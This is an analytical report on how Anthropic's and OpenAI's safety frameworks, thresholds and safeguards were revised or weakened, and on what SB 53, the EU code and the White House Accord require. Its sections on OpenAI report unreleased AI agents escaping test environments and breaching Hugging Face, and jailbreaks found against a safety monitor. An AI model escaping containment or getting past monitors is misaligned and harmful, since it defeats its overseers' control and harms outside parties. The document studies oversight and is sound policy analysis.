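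Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous, so reaching a threshold did not persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone, since the research organisation RAND had called the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose.

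Karnofsky adds a reason that applies to any launch gate with severe consequences: he expects people to assess risk more honestly when the answer does not trigger a pause. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, a major sacrifice with, in his view, little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

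Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thinks it was better to say so openly than to break them silently later. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka agrees with abandoning the old policy, which he considers unworkable, but thinks Anthropic should still answer for having made the promise. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

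Anthropic had already weakened its ability to keep the promise. In 2023 it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of the policy omitted this commitment.

The argument that early thresholds were guesses is weaker here than for the self-copying test. Anthropic had learned that self-copying was less dangerous than it feared, but what it learned about pausing concerned competitors, politics and cost, none of which makes a dangerous model safer. Karnofsky responds that promising to pause alone was a mistake from the beginning, because less careful companies would move ahead. If he is right, keeping the promise could have increased the total risk. That depends on how competitors and governments would have reacted to a pause, which nobody has tested.

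The old commitment never stopped a release, but Karnofsky credits the policy with making Claude much harder to jailbreak on dangerous topics, because many departments had to cooperate to meet the ASL-3 standard. He expects public goals to create enough pressure in future, since missing them would embarrass the company and count against staff in performance reviews. In the new policy, Anthropic also says it will try not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

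Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably, mainly because the new risk reports cover internal models and must explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. But they doubt that admitting unacceptable risk in a report would alarm the public as much as a pause would. They also noticed that radiological, nuclear and cyber risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation. The changelog entry for this version, the largest revision so far, only links to a blog post instead of listing the changes.

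### Ruling out automated AI research

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had described a problem with one of its rule-outs, the documented judgements that a model has not reached a threshold. The threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

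In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on automated research tasks, such as training a language model, forecasting a time series and writing a compiler. It also surveyed staff who used the model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the same combination of tests and survey. As models improved, they scored so highly on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer show they were below the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, keeping it at ASL-3 was "a non-trivial decision", according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

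In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold either, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had helped develop the idea of such policies, reviewed the evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the judgement rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees.

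A saturated test does not prove that a model can replace a researcher, since real research involves choosing problems and noticing mistakes over weeks. People who use the model every day may see weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but 16 respondents is a small sample. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do the job, as many as 17% of the wider group could disagree, at 95% confidence and assuming a random sample. Around the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's criterion was that most respondents should doubt that the model could automate a junior researcher's job, and that most should estimate that it sped up their work less than threefold. The first part could be met even if seven of the 16 said that the model could do the job.

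Vaughan thought staff intuitions should be enough to hold back a launch, but Anthropic used them to support a finding that stricter requirements did not apply. The respondents also worked for the company that would otherwise have had to meet those requirements, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure suggests that this matters.

Besides the rule-out, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6. At the launch of Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The report supplied much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic then removed the threshold when it rewrote the policy in February.

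| Date | Anthropic's threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | An early guess: a model that would be "a massive boost" to a malicious AI programme |
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
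| April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that progress means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress, probably through automation |

In July 2026 Anthropic also settled how the threshold applies when AI tools speed up research while other obstacles slow it down. Suppose AI capabilities have been advancing by 100 units a year. Research then gets harder, and the pace would fall to 50 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 100. The model does not cross the threshold, even though the tools doubled what the pace would otherwise have been, because progress is no faster than before.

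Anthropic says the threshold should detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself, and that a steady pace is not strong evidence of one. That is reasonable, and the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the definition also determines when other promises apply. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold. Otherwise, the policy requires a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, requests one. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay use the same definition. Changing the definition can therefore postpone all of these obligations, even if the change looks like a technical clarification.

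### Biology tests and early warning

Anthropic has also had trouble measuring biological risk. It reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

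The policy now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons. In March 2025, the higher threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state's weapons development. Under the current wording, which Anthropic revised in May 2026, a model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to reach the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in 2026, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. It judged the model to be below the higher one, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if there were no safeguards. That would arguably have met the 2025 wording, although the two versions describe different attackers.

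If Anthropic can only tentatively conclude that a model is below a threshold, it has little warning before a later model crosses it. The sixfold buffer in the 2023 policy was supposed to provide that warning, but Anthropic dropped it because it could not work out how large the buffer should be.

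## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: revised categories and disputed readings

Anthropic changed its policy mostly by publishing new versions. OpenAI also rewrote its safety framework, in April 2025, but its best-known dispute over the framework was about wording it had not changed. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model without safeguards that critics thought the framework required. OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the rule.

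### From a test score to a release decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests new models for three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a High model can help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, while a Critical one can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

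OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those should be, so it committed to halting development of any Critical model until it had.

The decision takes five steps:

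1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold.
2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
3. The group decides whether the model has reached the threshold or needs more study.
4. If the model is High, staff write a report on the ways it could cause severe harm and the safeguards against each.
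5. The group recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

The board can reverse the chief executive's decision, but the advisory group cannot stop a release. The chief executive appoints the group's members and may decide without them. After the Columbia accident, investigators wanted to take the authority to grant waivers away from the managers responsible for NASA's schedule, whereas at OpenAI the person who runs the business also makes the final safety decision.

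The test scores leave room for judgement too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three hacking tests and says that a model can excel at all of them without reaching High. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measured by having each model try 34 attacks on web applications three times each. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which chance alone could easily produce. The newer model improved more clearly on another test, completing 12 of 15 simulated network attacks compared with 8. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

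### What changed in April 2025

Under OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff graded each model in four risk categories, both with and without safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI (2025) still described this rule as current in February 2025, two months before replacing it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
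|---|---|---|
| Categories | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
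| Emergency drills | At least once a year, as a recommendation | A lower priority |
| Careless competitors | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |
| Changes to the framework | A written case with evidence for and against | Review and recommendation by the advisory group |

OpenAI had a good reason to drop the score. It had measured the effect of safeguards by running the same tests on the safeguarded model, and it came to see this method as flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but an attacker with a working jailbreak could still get the answers. Staff now assess each safeguard separately. But the new standard, "sufficiently minimize," lacks the pass mark that the old rule had, at least on paper.

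Without a pass mark, OpenAI could rely on its own judgment when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the automated monitor that blocks dangerous exchanges, and found six jailbreaks that worked on all six their sample requests. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that the testers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" and said it would fix them, without giving a date. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find and that anyone who used one would still face other safeguards, such as monitoring of suspicious accounts.

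That may well be right, since no monitor is perfect. But Fedora's developers and testers have to agree that a bug violates a criterion before they can waive it. OpenAI needed no waiver, because a known gap in one safeguard does not violate a criterion that requires only sufficient protection overall.

Removing the low and medium levels mattered less. OpenAI said these levels had played no part in its decisions, and a model still needed extra safeguards only once it reached High. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that everyone had agreed to the release of medium-risk models, but values the old levels as a scale for comparing models. OpenAI can now report that two successive models are both below High without saying how much closer the second is to that level.

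OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework nine days before it released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. It argued that the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and it kept rules on political manipulation outside the framework. The old category would probably not have stopped the update, because its "high" level described a model as persuasive as someone who can sway a whole country.

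The change to self-replication was more substantial. In 2023 a model that could survive and copy itself "in the wild" was rated critical, so OpenAI could not develop it further until safeguards had reduced the risk. In 2025 OpenAI moved this ability to a list of research subjects, saying that the ways it could cause harm were not yet clear enough for full tracking. If a model has the ability, the listed response is to make self-replication a tracked category again, so staff would have to amend the framework before it limited the model. Anthropic had also demoted self-copying, after deciding that its early threshold was too cautious.

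Some criteria became stricter. The 2023 version rated a model critical for hacking only if it could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, so a less capable model can reach the critical level. OpenAI also tied some baselines to fixed years. It compares a model's help with weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to the researchers' output in 2024. This prevents a dangerous model from looking harmless just because the previous year's model was nearly as dangerous.

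OpenAI published a list of twelve key changes with the new version, including the deleted levels and the lower priority for drills. The list doesn't mention that OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside audits and dropped the requirement to present evidence against a proposed change. That requirement would have helped prevent erosion, because people who want to relax a rule seldom present the case for keeping it.

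### If a competitor is less careful

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, and may then adjust its own safeguards only if it:

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
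- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

The last two conditions are fairly strong. Public acknowledgement would leave a record much like the one a waiver leaves. If two companies followed the same rule, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the other.

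The first condition is weaker, because it becomes easier to meet as competitors become more dangerous. Suppose a competitor's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 3%, and looser safeguards at OpenAI would add another 0.2 percentage points. That is a fifth of the original risk but only a fifteenth of the new one, so it looks less meaningful. If five companies each loosen their safeguards by this reasoning, together they add one percentage point to the yearly risk.

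A competitor's carelessness can also affect a release without triggering these conditions. OpenAI tells the advisory group to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review, and OpenAI could release the model without announcing any adjustment.

### What the text obliges OpenAI to do

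In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed how far the framework binds the people who use it. They drew on affordance theory, which studies how a thing's design makes some actions easier and others harder. They sorted provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action by the chief executive, the advisory group or the board's safety committee. They reserved "demand" and "refuse" for provisions that nobody can work around. They also compared the risks OpenAI prioritises with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk compiled from the research literature.

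The paper found that the framework requests tests for a small minority of these risks but does not require any tests. Subject to board oversight, the chief executive can skip the tests, reject the advisory group's recommendations and release models with dangerous capabilities. The paper concluded that the framework does not guarantee any measure to reduce risk.

This result follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is just a PDF file, and that a company can work around any such document. By that standard, no voluntary policy could require anything, however strict its wording. They also count environmental harm and other subjects that OpenAI never meant the framework to cover among the neglected risks. And they state that Sam Altman helped lead the safety committee, citing its founding announcement from May 2024, although he left the committee later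 that year.

Coggins and colleagues' account of who can overrule whom is more useful, but it does not show erosion, because the 2023 version of the framework already let the chief executive decide without the advisory group and explicitly allowed the release of medium-risk models. They acknowledge that they analysed only the 2025 version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gained some legal force in January 2026, when a California law began to require large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An unclear sentence in it could now expose OpenAI to a fine.

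### A condition in a different column

The following month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. One column of the framework's table describes the risks of such a model. Attackers might use it to automate cyberattacks, and "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, it might also get past OpenAI's own controls. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the required safeguards, which include protection against misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend, whenever OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. This column does not mention autonomy.

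The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the second column literally. It alleged that OpenAI had released a High model without the required misalignment safeguards and had therefore broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had already written in the system card published with the model that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions.

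OpenAI's condition is based on the words "in conjunction with" in the framework. It also has a rationale, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less able to escape its developer's control. The wording had puzzled at least one careful reader before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, said that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards.

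Another part of the framework supports the critics' reading. OpenAI lists several ways to meet the misalignment requirement, and one is to show through tests that the model lacks long-range autonomy. That option would seem to have no use if the requirement applied only to models with this autonomy. It makes more sense if every model with High hacking ability must meet the requirement, and models without long-range autonomy can do so easily.

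Critics read the framework as requiring OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy or protect against it, while OpenAI read it as allowing the company to wait for evidence that the model had autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for autonomy and relied on proxy tests, backed by its experts' judgement. Yet it had treated the same model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

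The evidence about the model was mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks, and another outside group found that it seldom deceived people. But OpenAI reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of work. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks.

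Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the rule did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans and change them when necessary. According to Nolan, penalties could reach millions of dollars, and the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute has no known official outcome.

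This kind of erosion is harder to spot than a rewritten threshold, because the framework's text is the same before and after the release. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy did something similar when he took "address" to mean presenting data about seal damage instead of preventing the damage. OpenAI at least published its interpretation, but only on the day it needed it, ten months after publishing the rule. An explanation written before anyone knew the model's test results would have been more convincing.

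In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the new laws. The document covers some risks from models used inside the company. But OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, so the unclear rule continued to matter.

In July 2026 critics raised a similar question about the Critical threshold. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally looked "awfully like" it met the Critical definition for hacking, and Johnston agreed. A High rating would let OpenAI continue developing the model with safeguards, while a Critical rating would require it to stop.

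### Pauses and new reviews

OpenAI tightened its rules between August and November 2026. Before that, unreleased models had got past the limits of their test environments, in one case breaching another company's systems. Tests had also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It said Astra had not been involved in the breach. It tightened security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

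On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but the quoted statement does not specify how much evidence would be enough.

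These steps were burdensome, but they may not have been all the framework required. OpenAI had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it announced a pause to only some of the work on Astra, and did not say that the new security measures met the missing Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching the threshold, but in February it had treated the same degree of doubt as enough to apply the High safeguards. The framework does not specify how to handle that doubt, so OpenAI could be cautious at one threshold and less so at the next without breaking a clear rule.

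OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was still working on the rewrite. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. This only partly excuses OpenAI, because it had replaced the categories, levels and release condition in 2025.

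Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models hard to predict.

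In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, staff use and customer release. Researchers keep a new model in a closed environment, without live internet access during training. OpenAI then tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it, and adds protection against misuse before releasing it to customers. A model must pass a review before staff use and another before release.

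The new reviews are stricter in one important respect, because they can stop a model before employees start using it. The 2025 framework mostly governed release, and applied to earlier stages mainly when a model was Critical or OpenAI foresaw a severe risk. If OpenAI enforces the requirement for safety documents, the people who want to continue training will have to show that it is safe, which puts the burden of proof where the Columbia investigators wanted it.

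OpenAI had an earlier warning in the February dispute, which was about protecting the company from a misaligned model used by its own staff, but it made such protection a priority only after another model had caused an incident. Nobody knows whether the disputed safeguards would have prevented that incident. OpenAI's response is also a poor test of how it handles near misses, because the breach had already harmed another company. The decision to restrict Astra is better evidence because it followed from test results, but it came so soon after the breach that the breach's influence is hard to rule out.

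OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model passes. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the cancellation was one small step and that governments should set enforceable limits.

OpenAI has since looked for a way to exercise such restraint without putting itself at too great a disadvantage to competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposed that all leading developers be required to prove that their safeguards are adequate at a series of agreed thresholds. The 2025 clause let OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless, but the new proposal would hold every company to the same requirement. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, though OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would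 pass.

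## What laws and public commitments require when a company changes its threshold

At the end of 2026, a California law, a European code of practice and an agreement with the White House all let companies write their own thresholds, but they differ in what a company must disclose when it changes one. OpenAI's proposal would go further and require every leading developer to prove that its safeguards are adequate.

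| | If a company changes a threshold | If it waives a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | It breaks the law if its framework required the safeguard, but has no specific duty to announce the waiver |
| EU Code of Practice | It must log the change and give regulators the new version within five business days | It must cover the departure and the reasons in its next review of the framework |
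| White House Accord | The announced deadlines include none for disclosing the change | An outside auditor might find the waiver |

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify where any threshold should be. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

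The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a summary of each new model's risk assessments by the day it releases the model.

A company could release a model under a new threshold before the 30 days run out. Suppose it raises a threshold on 1 March and on 10 March releases a model that would have failed the old one. It has until 31 March to publish and explain the change. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on 10 March, but the statute does not settle the point. The statute also does not define "material", so the company makes the first judgement about whether a change needs explaining.

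A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. That maximum equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

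An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made waivers easier to discover. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the draft would have required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to report any substantial failure to follow their own rules. Legislators removed both provisions.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews SB 53 a year after it passed. In that year, AI models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report says that under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify it. It supports this approach but concludes that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and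 ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also says the state still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be.

When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the case fits another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving its developer. Many near misses would therefore go unreported. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the hack, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

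Outsiders also have little official data to judge the first year by. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice or by other means. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties of signatories whose models could cause large-scale harm.

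A signatory that updates its safety framework must add a changelog entry with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the framework changed. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the update. It must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if something has seriously undermined it. Near misses can be grounds for an early review. The review must cover any times the company did not follow its framework, and why.

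This makes the European code better than SB 53 at exposing waivers, at least on paper. But the disclosures go mainly to the regulator. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Under SB 53, anyone can read the new threshold and the company's reasons for it.

The Code also limits how vague a threshold can be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes its requirement that risk tiers be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached. A company whose model reaches its highest tier therefore has to define another. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules by demanding information, gaining access to models or recalling them.

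### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the Accord's commitments as voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

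In December the White House added deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

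None of these deadlines requires a company to tell the public about a changed threshold or a waived safeguard. Auditors could still discover both, and they would start three years earlier than under California's abandoned draft. What they catch will depend largely on the January standards. An auditor who checks only whether a release followed the current framework would approve a model that passed because the company had loosened the framework the week before. To catch the change, the auditor would have to compare the current framework with earlier versions.

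*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That may change, since the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### How specific the companies' promises are

A duty to follow a framework requires only what the framework says. In December 2025, METR compared the policies of all twelve companies that had published one. All twelve policies explained how the company might update them, but only nine contained capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development.

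METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strong it was. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. These four areas carried equal weight. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

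| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
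| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

The first three columns of answers come from METR and the grades from Stelling and colleagues. Six companies had all three elements, yet their grades ranged from 18% to 34%. The median for all twelve companies was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting provisions that others already have.

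The low grades partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They graded published documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. A company could also earn a good mark for a clearly defined threshold that is far too high. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. They graded the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the commitment to pause.

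Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, in terms that outsiders could verify. Most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". This is the most important result for anyone trying to detect a changed threshold, because a company can accept more risk without changing such wording, and it would then have no modification to publish.

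### Two frameworks that became vaguer

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, before SB 53 took effect. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had been a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The next version of the framework refers only to "historical rates". Suppose AI progress ran at 100 units a year in 2020–2024 and 150 in 2025, and a model then raised it to 220 in 2026. That is 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate but only about 1.5 times the 2025 rate. Someone who took "historical" to mean recent could conclude that the model had not reached the threshold.

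Google DeepMind also replaced two hacking thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single, more general one. In a statement about updating its safety case after further testing, it changed "will" to "may". No single edit looks like a company abandoning a safeguard, and each might have had a good reason. Stelling and colleagues complained that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a change reflected learning or weakened a safeguard. They contrasted this with Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which came with a long public explanation.

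xAI's case looks worse. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability in tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI had never adopted the draft, and the timing does not prove why it dropped them. If a company covered by SB 53 deleted a threshold from a framework already in force, it would probably have to publish a justification, because the change would be hard to describe as immaterial.

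### A weaker threshold can still be lawful

The company would not need anyone's approval for that justification. A framework might bar release if a model helps novices complete more than 20% of the steps in making a weapon. If a new model reached 30%, the company could raise the limit to 35%, explain that its competitors' models are just as capable, publish the change and release the model. It would have met SB 53's duty to disclose the change, and the statute contains no minimum standard by which the attorney general could call 35% too high. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the general objection that "mere transparency is insufficient".

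The European rules are somewhat stronger here. Under the Code, the purpose of a framework is to keep risks acceptable, so the AI Office has grounds to question the new limit as well as the paperwork.

Defenders of disclosure think it is the right place to start. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. It argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. A company that has to publicly explain a change to its threshold may decide the change is not worth the criticism from customers, staff and legislators.

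Liability for false statements adds to this pressure. If the company in the example left 20% on its website but applied 35% in private, it would break its own framework, and if it also claimed to have complied, it would make a false statement. It would also have to hide the change from its own safety staff. SB 53 protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach directors at least quarterly. The risk that an employee will report the change is probably a better deterrent than a $1 million fine.

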